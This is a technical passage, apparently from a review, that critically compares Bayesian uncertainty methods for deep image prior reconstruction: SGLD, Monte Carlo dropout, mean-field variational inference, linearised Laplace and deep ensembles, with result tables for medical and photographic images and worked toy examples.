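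In inpainting, Cheng and colleagues emphasise that SGLD gains 1.03 dB over the original DIP, which reached 33.48 dB. Their best baseline is a fairer comparison, and the gain over it is 0.74 dB. Much of that comes from one picture of a house, where SGLD reached 40.13 dB and the baseline 37.00, with a standard deviation of 2.01 between runs. On the other ten pictures the average gain is 0.5 dB.

Cheng and colleagues observed that the squared residual under SGLD levelled off near the noise variance, s². A correct posterior should also produce this result. If the prior and noise model are right, a posterior draw is statistically interchangeable with the true weights, so its squared residual averages s² per pixel.

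But a sampler can pass this test without removing any noise. If the prior is so broad that it has no influence, the posterior for each pixel is centred on the noisy value and has variance s². The draws then have the right residual, but their mean is the noisy photograph. The PSNR of the mean is therefore better evidence than the residual, and it was good on these photographs.

### The failure on medical images

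Laves and colleagues could not reproduce this in 2020 on their three medical images. They used both their own implementation of SGLD and Cheng and colleagues' published code, and ran each method for at least 50,000 steps. The next table also includes Monte Carlo dropout, their proposed method, and SGLD with a variance output (an extra channel that predicts the noise at each pixel).

| Image | DIP | SGLD | SGLD with variance output | Dropout |
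|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scan | 23.64 | 23.58 | 24.82 | 29.88 |
| Ultrasound | 23.55 | 23.81 | 24.55 | 29.67 |
| X-ray | 23.28 | 23.50 | 24.60 | 31.19 |

SGLD ended within 0.3 dB of the plain DIP on all three images, so it had fitted the noise just as closely. When Laves and colleagues stopped every method at its best iteration, the methods scored almost the same. SGLD reached 29.89, 29.78 and 30.98 dB, and dropout reached 29.92, 29.70 and 31.22 dB, slightly below SGLD on the second image, an ultrasound. Dropout's advantage was that it stayed near its peak as training continued.

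They attribute the failure to Cheng and colleagues' constant step size, and tested this by multiplying the step size by a fixed factor at every iteration. The step sizes then form a geometric series, so the total distance the schedule allows can be expressed as a number of steps of the initial size.

| Factor per iteration | Equivalent number of initial steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | Poor reconstruction |
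| 0.999 | 1,000 | No overfitting |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | Overfitting |

The right-hand column looks like a typical DIP run, in which the image is too blurred after 100 steps, good after 1,000 and noisy after 10,000. A decaying step size limits how far the fit can go, but the user has to choose that limit. Laves and colleagues therefore call the decay equivalent to carefully applied early stopping, which removes SGLD's main advantage.

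The schedule does not meet the theoretical conditions either. A decaying geometric series has a finite sum, so Laves and colleagues held the step size constant once it fell below 10⁻⁸. This makes the sum of the step sizes infinite, but also the sum of their squares.

The missing decay also doesn't convincingly explain the overfitting. In the one-weight example, a constant step makes the samples spread too widely, whereas the SGLD runs settled on the noisy image. Noise that is too weak would explain this better. Cheng and colleagues scale their weight decay by the number of pixels, which suggests that their loss is an average over pixels, but they tie the injected noise only to the learning rate. If so, the correct noise variance is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of pixel values. A 256 by 256 medical image has a twelfth as many values as a 512 by 512 colour photograph, so it needs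 twelve times the noise variance. Neither paper reports varying the injected noise on its own, so this remains a guess.

The optimiser is another possible cause. Laves and colleagues implemented SGLD with Adam, which rescales the gradients. Unless the noise is rescaled in the same way, the samples do not come from the posterior.

Laves, Tölle and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior temperature optimized Bayesian models for inverse problems in medical imaging*, tuned SGLD's decay factor and weight decay against the true image. The tuned decay factor was 0.99993, which allows about 14,000 initial steps. After 50,000 denoising steps, SGLD reached a PSNR between 27.99 and 32.16 dB on four images, compared with about 23 dB for the plain DIP. The PSNR peak was wider than before, but SGLD still overfitted after it.

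### Noise that depends on the residual

A third group obtained better results with SGLD, although in shorter runs. Wang, Li and Ji (2022), in *Self-supervised Deep Image Restoration via Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, adjust the injected noise to keep the mean squared residual L close to the known noise variance s²:

θ(new) = θ − γ ∇L + β exp[ c (s²/L − 1) ] √γ ξ

Here ξ is standard normal noise, and β and c are constants. With c = 50, the paper's example value, the noise falls to 1% of its usual size when L is 10% above s², so the method behaves like ordinary gradient descent. When L is 10% below s², the noise is 259 times its usual size and pushes the network away from the overfitted solution.

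They tested the method on noisy data with a quarter of the usual measurements. The variational network in the table is an earlier method that gives each weight a normal distribution.

| Images | DIP | Variational network | SGLD | Adaptive SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 photographs | 27.36 | 28.67 | 28.59 | 29.35 |
| 68 photographs | 24.07 | 26.47 | 26.28 | 27.16 |
| 21 brain MRI scans, one-dimensional mask | 23.38 | 25.65 | 25.11 | 26.03 |
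| 21 brain MRI scans, radial mask | 24.54 | 27.07 | 26.30 | 27.37 |

Plain SGLD beats the DIP by 1.2 to 2.2 dB here, on both medical images and photographs, so SGLD does not always fail on medical data as it did for Laves and colleagues. That failure may depend on run length, since Wang and colleagues needed only about 10,000 steps for SGLD on the MRI scans.

The adaptive method is a good way to avoid overfitting when the noise level is known, but it is less clearly a way to measure uncertainty. Wang and colleagues show that their sampler converges to a distribution other than the posterior, one that depends on the weights only through L and peaks at L = s². This distribution favours weights with the right residual, but the broad-prior example shows that the right residual does not guarantee the right spread. They report only PSNRs, with no test of the variance.

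### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off each unit of a network with probability p, independently at each pass. Practitioners commonly use it to prevent overfitting during training and normally turn it off before making predictions. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and treat the varying outputs as approximate draws from the posterior. This is justified because, under certain assumptions, training with dropout and weight decay is a form of variational inference.

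Laves and colleagues applied this to the DIP in 2020 with p = 0.3, using the network with a variance output. They run the fitted network 25 times. If run t gives a pixel the brightness x̂ₜ and the noise variance σ̂ₜ², its epistemic and aleatoric variances add up to

(1/T) Σₜ (x̂ₜ − x̄)² + (1/T) Σₜ σ̂ₜ²

Here x̄ is the mean brightness and T is now the number of runs. The split follows from the law of total variance, by which a quantity's variance equals the variance of its conditional mean plus the mean of its conditional variance.

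The law is exact, but the epistemic term is only as good as the draws. Suppose the last layer adds up contributions cₖ from its units and rescales the sum to correct for the missing ones. With the weights fixed, dropout in that layer gives the pixel a variance of

p / (1 − p) · Σₖ cₖ²

At p = 0.3, a brightness of 0.6 has a standard deviation of 0.039 if it is the sum of 100 equal contributions, and 0.079 if it is the sum of 25. The formula doesn't include the noise level or whether the pixel was measured. Measurement still has an indirect effect, because the fit penalises spread in measured pixels but not in missing ones.

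The 2022 paper by Laves and colleagues shows how arbitrary the resulting width can be. They tuned the dropout rate for the best PSNR and obtained 0.251 for denoising but 0.0025 for inpainting. If the contributions were the same in both tasks, the variance would be 134 times smaller in inpainting. But in inpainting, unlike denoising, the data contain no information about some pixels, so the epistemic uncertainty should be large.

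Dropout also resists overfitting less well than it first seemed to. In the 2020 results, image quality with dropout stayed near its peak throughout the run. *A Mean-Field Variational Inference Approach to Deep Image Prior for Inverse Problems* (Tölle, Laves and Schlaefer, 2021) reports that dropout does overfit in denoising, but later and more slowly than a plain DIP.

### Mean-field variational inference

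Tölle and colleagues replace dropout with an explicit distribution. Each weight gets its own Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, independent of all the others, and at each step the method draws the weights as

θ = μ + σ ξ, with ξ drawn from N(0, 1)

It then adjusts every μ and σ to minimise

KL( q(θ) ‖ p(θ) ) − E[ log p(y | θ) ]

This is the negative of the evidence lower bound, with weights in place of latents. For one weight with a Gaussian prior of standard deviation σₚ, the KL term equals

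log(σₚ/σ) + (σ² + μ²) / 2σₚ² − ½

A weight with μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.01 adds 9.1 to the KL penalty under a prior with σₚ = 0.05, but only 3.2 under one with σₚ = 0.36. A narrow prior therefore keeps the weights small, which limits how much noise the network can copy. The method has twice as many parameters as a plain DIP and took 2.2 times as long to denoise an image, compared with 1.13 times for dropout and 2.76 times for SGLD.

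A mean-field approximation assumes that the weights are independent. They are usually dependent in the posterior, because the measurement constrains combinations of weights. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = θ₁ + θ₂ and x₂ = θ₁ − θ₂, with a standard normal prior on each weight. Pixel 1 is measured with noise variance 0.01, and pixel 2 is missing. The exact posterior and the best mean-field approximation have these standard deviations:

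| | Exact posterior | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| Measured pixel | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Missing pixel | 1.41 | 0.14 |

The measurement fixes the sum of the weights but not their difference. An approximation with independent weights can't be narrow along the sum and wide along the difference, so its width ends up close to the one that fits the measured pixel. The error bar for the missing pixel is then ten times too small. A real network is far more complicated, but its posterior also has directions that the data don't constrain, and an uncertainty map matters most there. The 2022 paper acknowledges that the approximation usually understates uncertainty and suggests correcting it afterwards.

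In the experiments of Tölle and colleagues, the mean-field network did not overfit in denoising or super-resolution. It was about as accurate as the other methods were with early stopping, so the benefit is again not having to choose when to stop. On dermatological photographs with hair masked out, its uncertainty was higher under the hair than in the skin lesion, as it should be, whereas SGLD and dropout showed high uncertainty in the lesion itself. This comparison is only visual, because there is no photograph of the skin beneath the hair.

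### Temperatures near zero

In their 2022 paper, Laves and colleagues add a temperature to the mean-field method and tune it together with the width of the prior, again for the highest PSNR. The best temperatures ranged from 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ for denoising down to 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for CT. At T = 1, which leaves the posterior unscaled, the PSNR of one CT reconstruction was 15.1 dB, compared with 34.51 dB at the tuned temperature. They conclude that the unscaled posterior is inferior. Others have observed the same "cold posterior" effect in trained networks, but researchers disagree about its cause.

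Part of the effect may come from how the loss is scaled. The published Gaussian loss is an average over N pixels, which equals 2/N times the negative log-likelihood. If the code uses the same average, the ordinary posterior corresponds to T = 2/N, which is 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ for a 256 by 256 image. T = 1 would then weaken the likelihood by a factor of about 33,000, and a terrible reconstruction would be unsurprising. The temperature tuned for denoising would still be about 54 times lower than that of the ordinary posterior.

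A low temperature is a serious problem for error bars, whatever its cause. In a Gaussian model, the posterior variance is proportional to the temperature T, while the mean stays the same. PSNR depends only on the reconstruction, so tuning for PSNR can shrink the spread almost to zero without lowering the score.

The tuned method had the highest PSNR of the Bayesian methods in nearly every test. In CT from 45 projections, it beat the plain DIP by 0.4 to 1.5 dB on four lung scans, while tuned dropout and SGLD were both worse than the plain DIP on all four. The plain DIP did not overfit in this test, so dropout and SGLD had little to gain from averaging over weights.

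### Which image the calibration scores refer to

All three papers by this group describe their uncertainty as well calibrated, and all three support this with the uncertainty calibration error (UCE).

The 2020 paper defines the error against the noisy image, so a network that copies the noise and predicts no variance has a perfect UCE. This is why SGLD with a variance output had a lower UCE than dropout after convergence, although its typical error against the clean image was 6% of the brightness range on the X-ray. The definition also makes dropout's score misleading, because dropout's mean uncertainty was close to the noise level in all three images. That is far too wide for the clean image, where dropout's typical error on the X-ray was under 3% of the range.

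Tölle and colleagues print the following UCE values in an appendix, without giving a unit or saying which image the errors refer to.

| Task | SGLD | Dropout | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, X-ray | 0.915 | 0.258 | 0.093 |
| Denoising, retinal scan | 0.815 | 0.144 | 0.073 |
| Denoising, ultrasound | 0.799 | 0.309 | 0.134 |
| Super-resolution, MRI | 0.012 | 0.349 | 0.069 |

Mean-field is best in denoising, but SGLD is best by a wide margin in super-resolution. A gap of 0.093 would be terrible on the brightness scale from 0 to 1, where it is about nine times the variance of the added noise (0.01), but small if it is a percentage, which would make it 0.00093.

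The 2022 tables list both PSNR and UCE, which makes a check possible because PSNR determines the mean squared error against the clean image. The values below are for the first test image in two tasks, with the squared error as a percentage.

| Task | Method | PSNR | Squared error, % | UCE as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | Dropout | 32.31 | 0.059 | 0.048 |
| CT | SGLD | 32.89 | 0.051 | 0.045 |
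| CT | Mean-field with tuned temperature | 34.51 | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Denoising | Dropout | 30.87 | 0.082 | 1.12 |
| Denoising | SGLD | 30.03 | 0.099 | 80.5 |
| Denoising | Mean-field with tuned temperature | 30.91 | 0.081 | 0.99 |

In CT, the printed UCE is between 0.76 and 1.13 times the squared error for every method on all four scans. This close match strongly suggests that the UCE is a percentage and that the errors refer to the clean image. It also shows a problem with the maps, because a blank map, with zero variance at every pixel, has a UCE exactly equal to the squared error. The tuned mean-field method scores 0.034 on the first scan, where a blank map would score 0.035, and on the third scan a blank map would do better. The method's lower UCE thus mostly reflects its more accurate reconstruction. Variances close to zero would produce this pattern, and a temperature of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰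 would make them that small. The CT maps have no aleatoric part to compensate, because each X-ray measurement adds up many dependent pixels and the method cannot handle their joint variance.

In denoising, by contrast, the error bars are too wide if the UCE also refers to the clean image. The stated variance must then average at least 0.0091, while the squared error is 0.0008, so the error bars are more than three times too wide because they include the noise. If the UCE refers to the noisy image instead, a blank uncertainty map would score about 1.0, roughly the same as the method's 0.99. An output stuck near zero would explain SGLD's UCE of 80.5, because the network outputs the negative logarithm of the variance, and a value near zero means a variance near 1. Laves and colleagues report that SGLD's aleatoric output collapsed.

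The same interpretation would explain why SGLD scored so well in 2020 and so badly in 2021. With noise of variance 0.01, a network that has copied the noise and predicts almost no uncertainty would score about 1.0% against the clean image, and SGLD scored between 0.80% and 0.92%. The same output would score close to zero against the noisy image.

None of these scores is evidence that the maps are well calibrated for the clean image. The maps may still rank pixels usefully. In the CT example shown in the 2022 paper, only the mean-field map showed high uncertainty around the ribs, where all the methods made their largest errors. But the paper reports no correlation or interval coverage to support this.

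### Choosing the prior without the true image

The prior over the weights determines how much noise the network copies and how wide the error bars are, but we have little basis for choosing it. Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, observes that the effects of individual weights cannot be interpreted, which rules out an informative prior. Trained networks have the same problem. *probly* (2026), which describes software for uncertainty in machine learning, sets the prior standard deviation to 0.5 for one image classification dataset and 0.05 for another. For the second dataset, it also centres the prior on weights from earlier training, which an untrained network does not have.

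Tölle and colleagues searched for the prior standard deviation that gave the highest PSNR against the true image, and obtained 0.05 for denoising, 0.1 for super-resolution and 0.36 for inpainting. The inpainting value means little because the PSNR varied by only about 0.1 dB across the range they searched, and because PSNR can't measure how well the network filled in the skin under the hair without a true image of that skin.

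A user who has only the damaged image cannot repeat this search. Tölle and colleagues argue that one search per type of task is enough, so the user could use a setting found on similar images whose true versions are available. This needs far fewer clean images than training a network. The search is also practical, taking about 14 hours for eleven steps in the 2022 paper. But this approach still requires some clean images, which a DIP was supposed to do without, and a setting that suits chest X-rays may not suit an unusual object.

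If the noise level is known, the user could instead choose the prior so that the squared residual matches it, much as Wang and colleagues do with their injected noise. This helps to avoid fitting the noise but does not determine the error bars for missing pixels. The user could also choose the prior with the highest marginal likelihood, p(y), which needs only the measurement. The evidence lower bound could be used as a substitute, though a mean-field bound may be too loose to identify the best prior. Antorán and colleagues use a marginal likelihood for a linearised network, rather than a distribution over all the weights of the original network, and report better calibration than earlier probabilistic versions of the DIP.

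Recent work has not settled this question for weight posteriors. *Bayesian PINNs for uncertainty-aware inverse problems (BPINN-IP)* (Mohammad-Djafari, 2026) combines a prior on the weights with a prior on the expected output image, and uses variational inference and dropout to obtain means and variances. A prior on the image is easier to justify than one on the weights, because people know something about images. The published results, for deblurring and super-resolution, are preliminary. *Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging* (2025) criticises Bayesian reconstruction networks for often treating aleatoric uncertainty as additive Gaussian noise. This is reasonable for sensor noise, but a single Gaussian can't represent a missing region that two quite different images would fill equally well.

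## How can error bars be put around a single fitted reconstruction?

A posterior over all the weights has to cover every network that fits the measurement. It is much easier to keep one fitted network and ask how far its weights could move before the image stopped agreeing with the data. Antorán and colleagues (2022) do this with the linearised deep image prior. They replace the network with its tangent at the fitted weights, for which the Bayesian calculation has an exact formula, and put the resulting error bars around the fitted network's image, which doesn't change.

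### From a fit to a covariance

The method has five steps.

1. Fit the network by minimising ‖A x(θ) − y‖² + λ TV(x(θ)), where x(θ) is the image it produces from its fixed input, TV is total variation and λ is a weight. Call the fitted weights θ̂ and the image x̂.
2. Compute J, the derivatives of every pixel with respect to every weight at θ̂, and replace the network with its tangent, h(θ) = x̂ + J(θ − θ̂).
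3. Give the weights a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance Σ_θ, which gives the image a prior covariance Σ_x = J Σ_θ Jᵀ.
4. Choose the noise variance s² and the settings of the prior by maximising the marginal likelihood.
5. Compute the posterior covariance of the image:

Σ_post = Σ_x − Σ_x Aᵀ (A Σ_x Aᵀ + s² I)⁻¹ A Σ_x

The square roots of its diagonal are the standard deviations of the pixels.

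The penalty in step 1 improves the image and also lets the fit run nearly to convergence without copying much of the noise. The calculation assumes that θ̂ is a peak of the posterior, so it doesn't suit a fit that the user stopped early. Even with the penalty, the fit can lose some quality late in the run, as it did in the walnut tests of Arridge and colleagues.

Arridge and colleagues use the name "linearised DIP" for a different approximation, which takes the tangent at the random starting weights and breaks down with Adam. A tangent at the fitted weights doesn't depend on the path the optimiser took to reach them. It only has to approximate the network over the range of weights that are plausible under the posterior.

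The method is feasible because the matrix to invert in step 5 has only one row per measurement. For the walnut scan in the 2022 paper, this matrix has 7,680 rows and takes 0.24 GB of memory. A covariance matrix over the 251,001 pixels would take 250 GB, and one over the roughly three million weights would take about 35 TB.

The formula is the same as for a Gaussian process with kernel Σ_x, but this kernel contains J, which depends on the fitted image. The error bars can therefore vary with the image, but the method uses the measurement twice.

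### One weight and two pixels

Suppose a network has a single weight θ and produces the pixels x₁ = θ² and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5θ. Pixel 1 has a measured value of 0.64, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and pixel 2 is missing. If the penalty is negligible, gradient descent from a positive starting weight ends at θ̂ = 0.8, which gives the image (0.64, 0.9). The derivatives there are J = (1.6, 0.5). With a prior variance of 1 on the weight, the posterior variances are

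pixel 1: 2.56 − 2.56² / (2.56 + 0.01) = 0.00996

pixel 2: 0.25 − 0.8² / (2.56 + 0.01) = 0.00097

The standard deviation is 0.100 for pixel 1 and 0.031 for pixel 2, the missing pixel, whose 90% interval runs from 0.85 to 0.95. Pixel 2 has the smaller error bar because both pixels depend on the same weight, and a change in that weight moves pixel 2 less than a third as far as pixel 1. In a real network, the measurement leaves many combinations of weights unconstrained, so the prior determines the width of the error bars.

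If the measured value were 0.04, the fitted weight would be 0.2 and the derivatives would be (0.4, 0.5). The standard deviation of pixel 2 would be 0.121, about four times as large, even though the same pixel is missing.

### A Gaussian stand-in for total variation

The Laplace method, the usual way to turn a penalty into a Gaussian prior, uses the penalty's curvature at the solution. Total variation is a sum of absolute differences such as |x₁ − x₂|. The graph of each difference is two straight lines that meet in a kink, so the second derivative is zero wherever it exists. A direct Laplace approximation would therefore lose the prior completely and leave the posterior undefined in every direction that the data don't determine. One could smooth the kink, but Antorán and colleagues point out that the result can depend heavily on how much one smooths it.

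They use a smooth Gaussian prior instead. Within each convolutional filter, two weights at distance d have prior covariance σ² exp(−d/ℓ), where σ² is the prior variance and ℓ is a length scale. A larger ℓ makes the filters smoother, which tends to produce smoother images.

The link to total variation is easiest to see when the same prior applies directly to pixels. Two neighbouring pixels then have correlation ρ = exp(−1/ℓ), and the average absolute difference between them is

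(2/√π) σ √(1 − ρ)

With σ = 0.2, this difference is 0.18 for ℓ = 1 and 0.07 for ℓ = 10. A prior that favours low total variation therefore amounts to one that favours large ℓ. For the network, converting a prior on total variation into a prior on ℓ requires the expected total variation to either always rise or always fall as ℓ grows. Antorán and colleagues found numerically that this holds in networks fitted to 50 images, but they have no proof.

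The Gaussian stand-in worked at least as well as total variation itself. In a test without a network, on simulated scans from five angles, the log-likelihood of the true image was 0.65 with the Gaussian stand-in, 0.49 with total variation and 0.30 with independent pixels. It was 1.63 with the linearised DIP.

The remaining settings come from the marginal likelihood:

log p(y) ≈ −‖y − A x̂‖² / 2s² − ½ θₕᵀ Σ_θ⁻¹ θₕ − ½ log |A Σ_x Aᵀ + s² I| + constant

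Here θₕ is the set of best weights for the tangent model. The first term penalises a noise level that is too low for the misfit, the second a prior that is too narrow for the weights, and the third a prior so wide that it allows almost any measurement. In the one-weight example, the best prior variance is about 0.64, the square of the fitted weight. The full method adds the preference for low total variation to this objective.

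### Simulated scans of characters

Antorán and colleagues simulated CT scans of 50 handwritten Japanese characters, each 28 by 28 pixels. The network had 76,905 weights, few enough that they could compute the covariance exactly. They compared the linearised DIP with Monte Carlo dropout and with a DIP that had the same error bar at every pixel. The table gives the log-likelihood per pixel with 5% noise.

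| Angles | Same error bar everywhere | Dropout | Linearised, marginal likelihood only | Linearised, with total variation prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.90 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.60 | 2.57 | 2.59 |
| 20 | 1.85 | 1.87 | 2.94 | 2.96 |
| 30 | 2.02 | 2.05 | 3.09 | 3.11 |

With five angles, the linearised DIP's lead of 1.16 over dropout means it gave the true pixel values about 3.2 times the probability density, as a geometric mean. Dropout had the higher PSNR at every setting except five angles, so better images don't explain the linearised DIP's advantage. The total variation prior made almost no difference, perhaps because the strokes are only a few pixels wide and edges take up much of each image.

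A tougher baseline is a constant error bar equal to each image's actual root-mean-square error. For images on a scale from 0 to 1, its log-likelihood, calculated from the PSNR, is about 1.05 with 5 angles and 2.37 with 30. The linearised DIP scores 0.85 and 0.74 higher, respectively, so its uncertainty map contains information about where the errors are. Dropout scores lower than the constant error bar.

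Dropout may have performed poorly partly because its rate was set to 0.05, whereas Laves and colleagues had used 0.3 in 2020. If the units' contributions stayed the same, the lower rate would make the variance about eight times smaller. Antorán and colleagues chose the linearised DIP's penalty weight and number of iterations using 50 other characters whose true images they knew, and they chose the competing methods' settings in the same way. A user with one scan wouldn't have such images.

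### The walnut scan

The harder test was to reconstruct one slice of a walnut, 501 by 501 pixels, from a real X-ray scan using 60 angles. A reconstruction from a much denser scan served as the true image. The network had been pretrained on synthetic pictures of ellipses to save time, so it was not strictly untrained, and its input was a rough reconstruction instead of random noise.

They calculated the log-likelihood for single pixels and for blocks, where the predicted distribution includes correlations between pixels. All values are per pixel.

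| Method | Single pixels | 2 by 2 blocks | 10 by 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.03 | 1.68 | 2.47 |
| Linearised, marginal likelihood only | 2.09 | 2.25 | 2.43 |
| Linearised, with total variation prior | 2.21 | 2.40 | 2.60 |

The linearised DIP does better than dropout by 2.18 for single pixels, but by only 0.13 for 10 by 10 blocks. Without the total variation prior, dropout does slightly better at that block size.

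A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar errors. A score for single pixels penalises an overconfident method for the same mistake at every pixel, so if two neighbouring pixels are both too bright by 0.15, the mistake counts twice. A block score counts much of it only once if the method also predicts that neighbouring errors are correlated.

| Stated standard deviation | Log-likelihood per pixel, treated as independent | With a stated correlation of 0.5 |
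|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (overconfident) | −2.42 | −0.85 |
| 0.15 (correct size) | 0.48 | 0.72 |

Including the correlation cuts the gap from 2.90 to 1.57. In general, for n pixels with stated correlation ρ, it divides the penalty per pixel for a shared error by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which is about 50 for a 10 by 10 block with ρ = 0.5.

The large advantage matters to someone reading an uncertainty map one pixel at a time. Estimating the average density of a region requires the correlations between pixels, and for that purpose this test shows little difference. However, the test may understate the linearised DIP's correlations, because Antorán and colleagues stabilised estimates from a limited number of samples with a formula that halves every covariance between different pixels.

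The paper is inconsistent about the quality of dropout's reconstruction. According to the text, dropout has a poor PSNR compared with the standard DIP, but the results table lists 26.35 dB for both. Their scores differ only on the structural similarity index (a measure of visual resemblance on which 1 is perfect), with 0.730 for dropout and 0.789 for the DIP. The comparison omits SGLD because Antorán and colleagues could not get competitive CT reconstructions from it.

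In his 2024 thesis, Antorán Cabiscol checked how often intervals of different widths contained the true values in the same walnut slice. Dropout's intervals were all too narrow. The linearised DIP with the total variation prior gave intervals that were consistently too wide, so counting the data twice had not made them too narrow. He suspects that the fit of the prior's settings had not converged.

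### Computing time

Almost all the computing time goes into choosing the prior. On one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, the walnut took as follows.

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Fitting the pretrained DIP | under 0.1 |
| Choosing the settings by marginal likelihood only | 26.2 |
| Choosing them with the total variation prior | 35.4 |
| Building the measurement covariance | 2.7 |
| Drawing 4,096 samples | 2.4 |

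Choosing the settings is slow because the log-determinant in the marginal likelihood changes with the prior, and the optimisation takes thousands of steps. Drawing samples is easier to speed up. A compressed version of J and an iterative solver cut sampling to about 0.3 hours, including building the compressed matrix. On ten characters with 5% noise, these shortcuts lowered the log-likelihood from 2.80 to 2.62.

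*Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace*, a 2022 paper whose method the thesis also uses, avoids the log-determinant. It replaces the total variation prior with a "g-prior", which scales the weights so that they all contribute equally to the predicted variance of the measurements. This leaves only the prior precision a (the inverse of the variance) to choose. The method alternates between two steps.

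1. Draw a few samples from the posterior and use them to estimate γ, the effective number of weight directions that the data determine.
2. Set a = γ / ‖θₕ‖², then repeat.

On the walnut, this settled within about four rounds, even with only two samples per round. Choosing the prior took 12 minutes, compared with 21 hours for the older method. The log-likelihood rose to 2.34 for single pixels and 2.87 for 10 by 10 blocks, which widened the lead over dropout on blocks from 0.13 to 0.40.

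Antorán Cabiscol found this version only slightly underconfident and concluded that the simpler prior "dominated" the one built for total variation. But he fixed the noise variance at 1 instead of estimating it, so the good calibration may partly depend on the scale of the data.

The faster method could also handle 15,360 measurements, too many for the older method, and choosing the prior took 15 minutes. The single-pixel score fell slightly, to 2.31, because the errors shrank faster than the stated standard deviations. Antorán Cabiscol also produced error bars for a whole walnut in three dimensions, with about 4.65 million voxels and 1.6 million measurements. He could run only four rounds, and the error bars were too small where the errors were largest.

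### Choosing scan angles

Error bars that depend on the picture can help to decide where to measure next. Barbano, Leuschner and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Experimental Design for Computed Tomography with the Linearised Deep Image Prior*, start with a quick pilot scan from five evenly spaced angles and fit a linearised DIP to it. If A_β is the forward operator for a scan at angle β, they choose the angle with the largest

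trace( A_β Σ_post A_βᵀ )

This is the total predicted variance of the new measurements, up to a constant for noise. They then update the covariance and choose again. The update doesn't need the new measured values, so they can plan the whole scan after the pilot. The linearised DIP puts most of its prior variance near edges, so the method favours angles that reveal them.

Barbano and colleagues tested this on 30 synthetic images of 128 by 128 pixels, made of rectangles that shared a preferred direction. With 10 to 15 angles, the chosen angles gave a PSNR more than 1.5 dB higher than the same number of evenly spaced ones. In this range, the method needed about 30% fewer angles to match even spacing. The advantage shrank as the number of angles grew. It also held when the final reconstruction used total variation without a network. Simpler Gaussian priors, whose error bars do not depend on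 the pilot scan, did no better than random angles. The test images suit the method because their edges share a direction, and the team left real measurements to future work.

### Only one solution

The error bars cover only images close to the fitted one. In the one-weight example, a weight of −0.8 fits the measured pixel just as well as 0.8 does, and the prior makes the two equally probable. The weight of −0.8 gives the missing pixel a value of 0.1, far outside the stated interval of 0.85 to 0.95. The full posterior would put half its probability near 0.1 and half near the fitted value.

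Antorán and colleagues accept this limit for two reasons. A network's posterior has many separate peaks, which makes the full calculation intractable, whereas the tangent model has an exact formula. They also argue that users without training in probability would have little use for a full posterior, and may find a single image with an error bar at each pixel easier to interpret. The second reason is weaker, because these users are unlikely to realise that the error bars leave out other solutions. More recent work on Laplace methods has the same limit. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) describes the approximation as a pragmatic, local estimate around one trained solution.

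The tangent can also be inaccurate close to the fitted weights. *NestyNet. II. Coherent Function-Space Posteriors from Scientific Neural Surrogates* (2026), which uses a related method outside imaging, tests for this by comparing the linear and quadratic changes in the output along each direction of the posterior. In the one-weight example, when the weight moves by one posterior standard deviation, the linear change in pixel 1 is 0.100 and the quadratic change is only 0.004. With a measured value of 0.04, the changes are 0.097 and 0.059, so the tangent approximates the output poorly. A DIP user could run the same test, but it would not reveal a separate solution such as a weight of −0.8.

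## What does the disagreement of an ensemble measure?

Refitting the network from different random starts can reach solutions that fall outside the error bars around a single fit. In the one-weight example, gradient descent ends at a weight of 0.8 from a positive start and at −0.8 from a negative one. If the starting weights follow a standard normal distribution, about half the fits set the missing pixel to 0.9 and the rest set it to 0.1. The standard deviation across fits is 0.4, compared with 0.031 from the tangent. With only five fits, the chance that all of them end at the same solution is one in 16. At the measured pixel, however, every fit returns exactly 0.64, although the noise in that measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1.

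### The deep ensemble recipe

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed separately trained networks as a simple alternative to Bayesian neural networks.

1. Give each network two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², and train both by minimising the negative log-likelihood.
2. Start M networks from different random weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
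3. Train each network on the whole dataset, in its own random order. An optional extra, adversarial training, adds inputs shifted slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Average the M predicted distributions with equal weights.

The result is a mixture of Gaussians, with mean and variance

μ* = (1/M) Σ μₘ

σ*² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)²

The first part of the variance is the average noise that the networks predict, and the second is their disagreement.

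Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested disagreement alone as a measure of uncertainty. They trained five networks on the squared error, without a variance output, to predict the release years of songs. The 80% intervals computed from the networks' disagreement contained only 20% of the test values. If the errors were Gaussian, the standard deviation of the five predictions was about a fifth of the typical error.

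On a dataset of Boston house prices, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 17.28 for five such networks, 2.55 for a single network with a variance output, and 2.41 for the full recipe. Most of the improvement therefore came from the predicted variance. This comparison puts disagreement at a disadvantage, because the test values contain noise and disagreement has no noise term.

### Refitting one image

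To build an ensemble of deep image priors, the user fits the same measurement M times, each time with a new latent input z and new starting weights. If fit m gives pixel i the value xₘᵢ, the reconstruction is the average x̄ᵢ, and the spread is

sᵢ² = 1/(M − 1) · Σₘ (xₘᵢ − x̄ᵢ)²

With five fits, dividing by M, as in the mixture formula, would make the variance 20% too small on average. Dividing by M − 1 corrects this bias, but the estimated standard deviation is still uncertain by about 35% with five fits and about 16% with 20.

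A DIP has fewer sources of disagreement than a trained network because it uses the whole measurement at every step and so has no random data order. The variance output predicts the noise in the next photograph, so it helps less with the clean image, where the ensemble's spread alone has to account for the whole error.

### A single component

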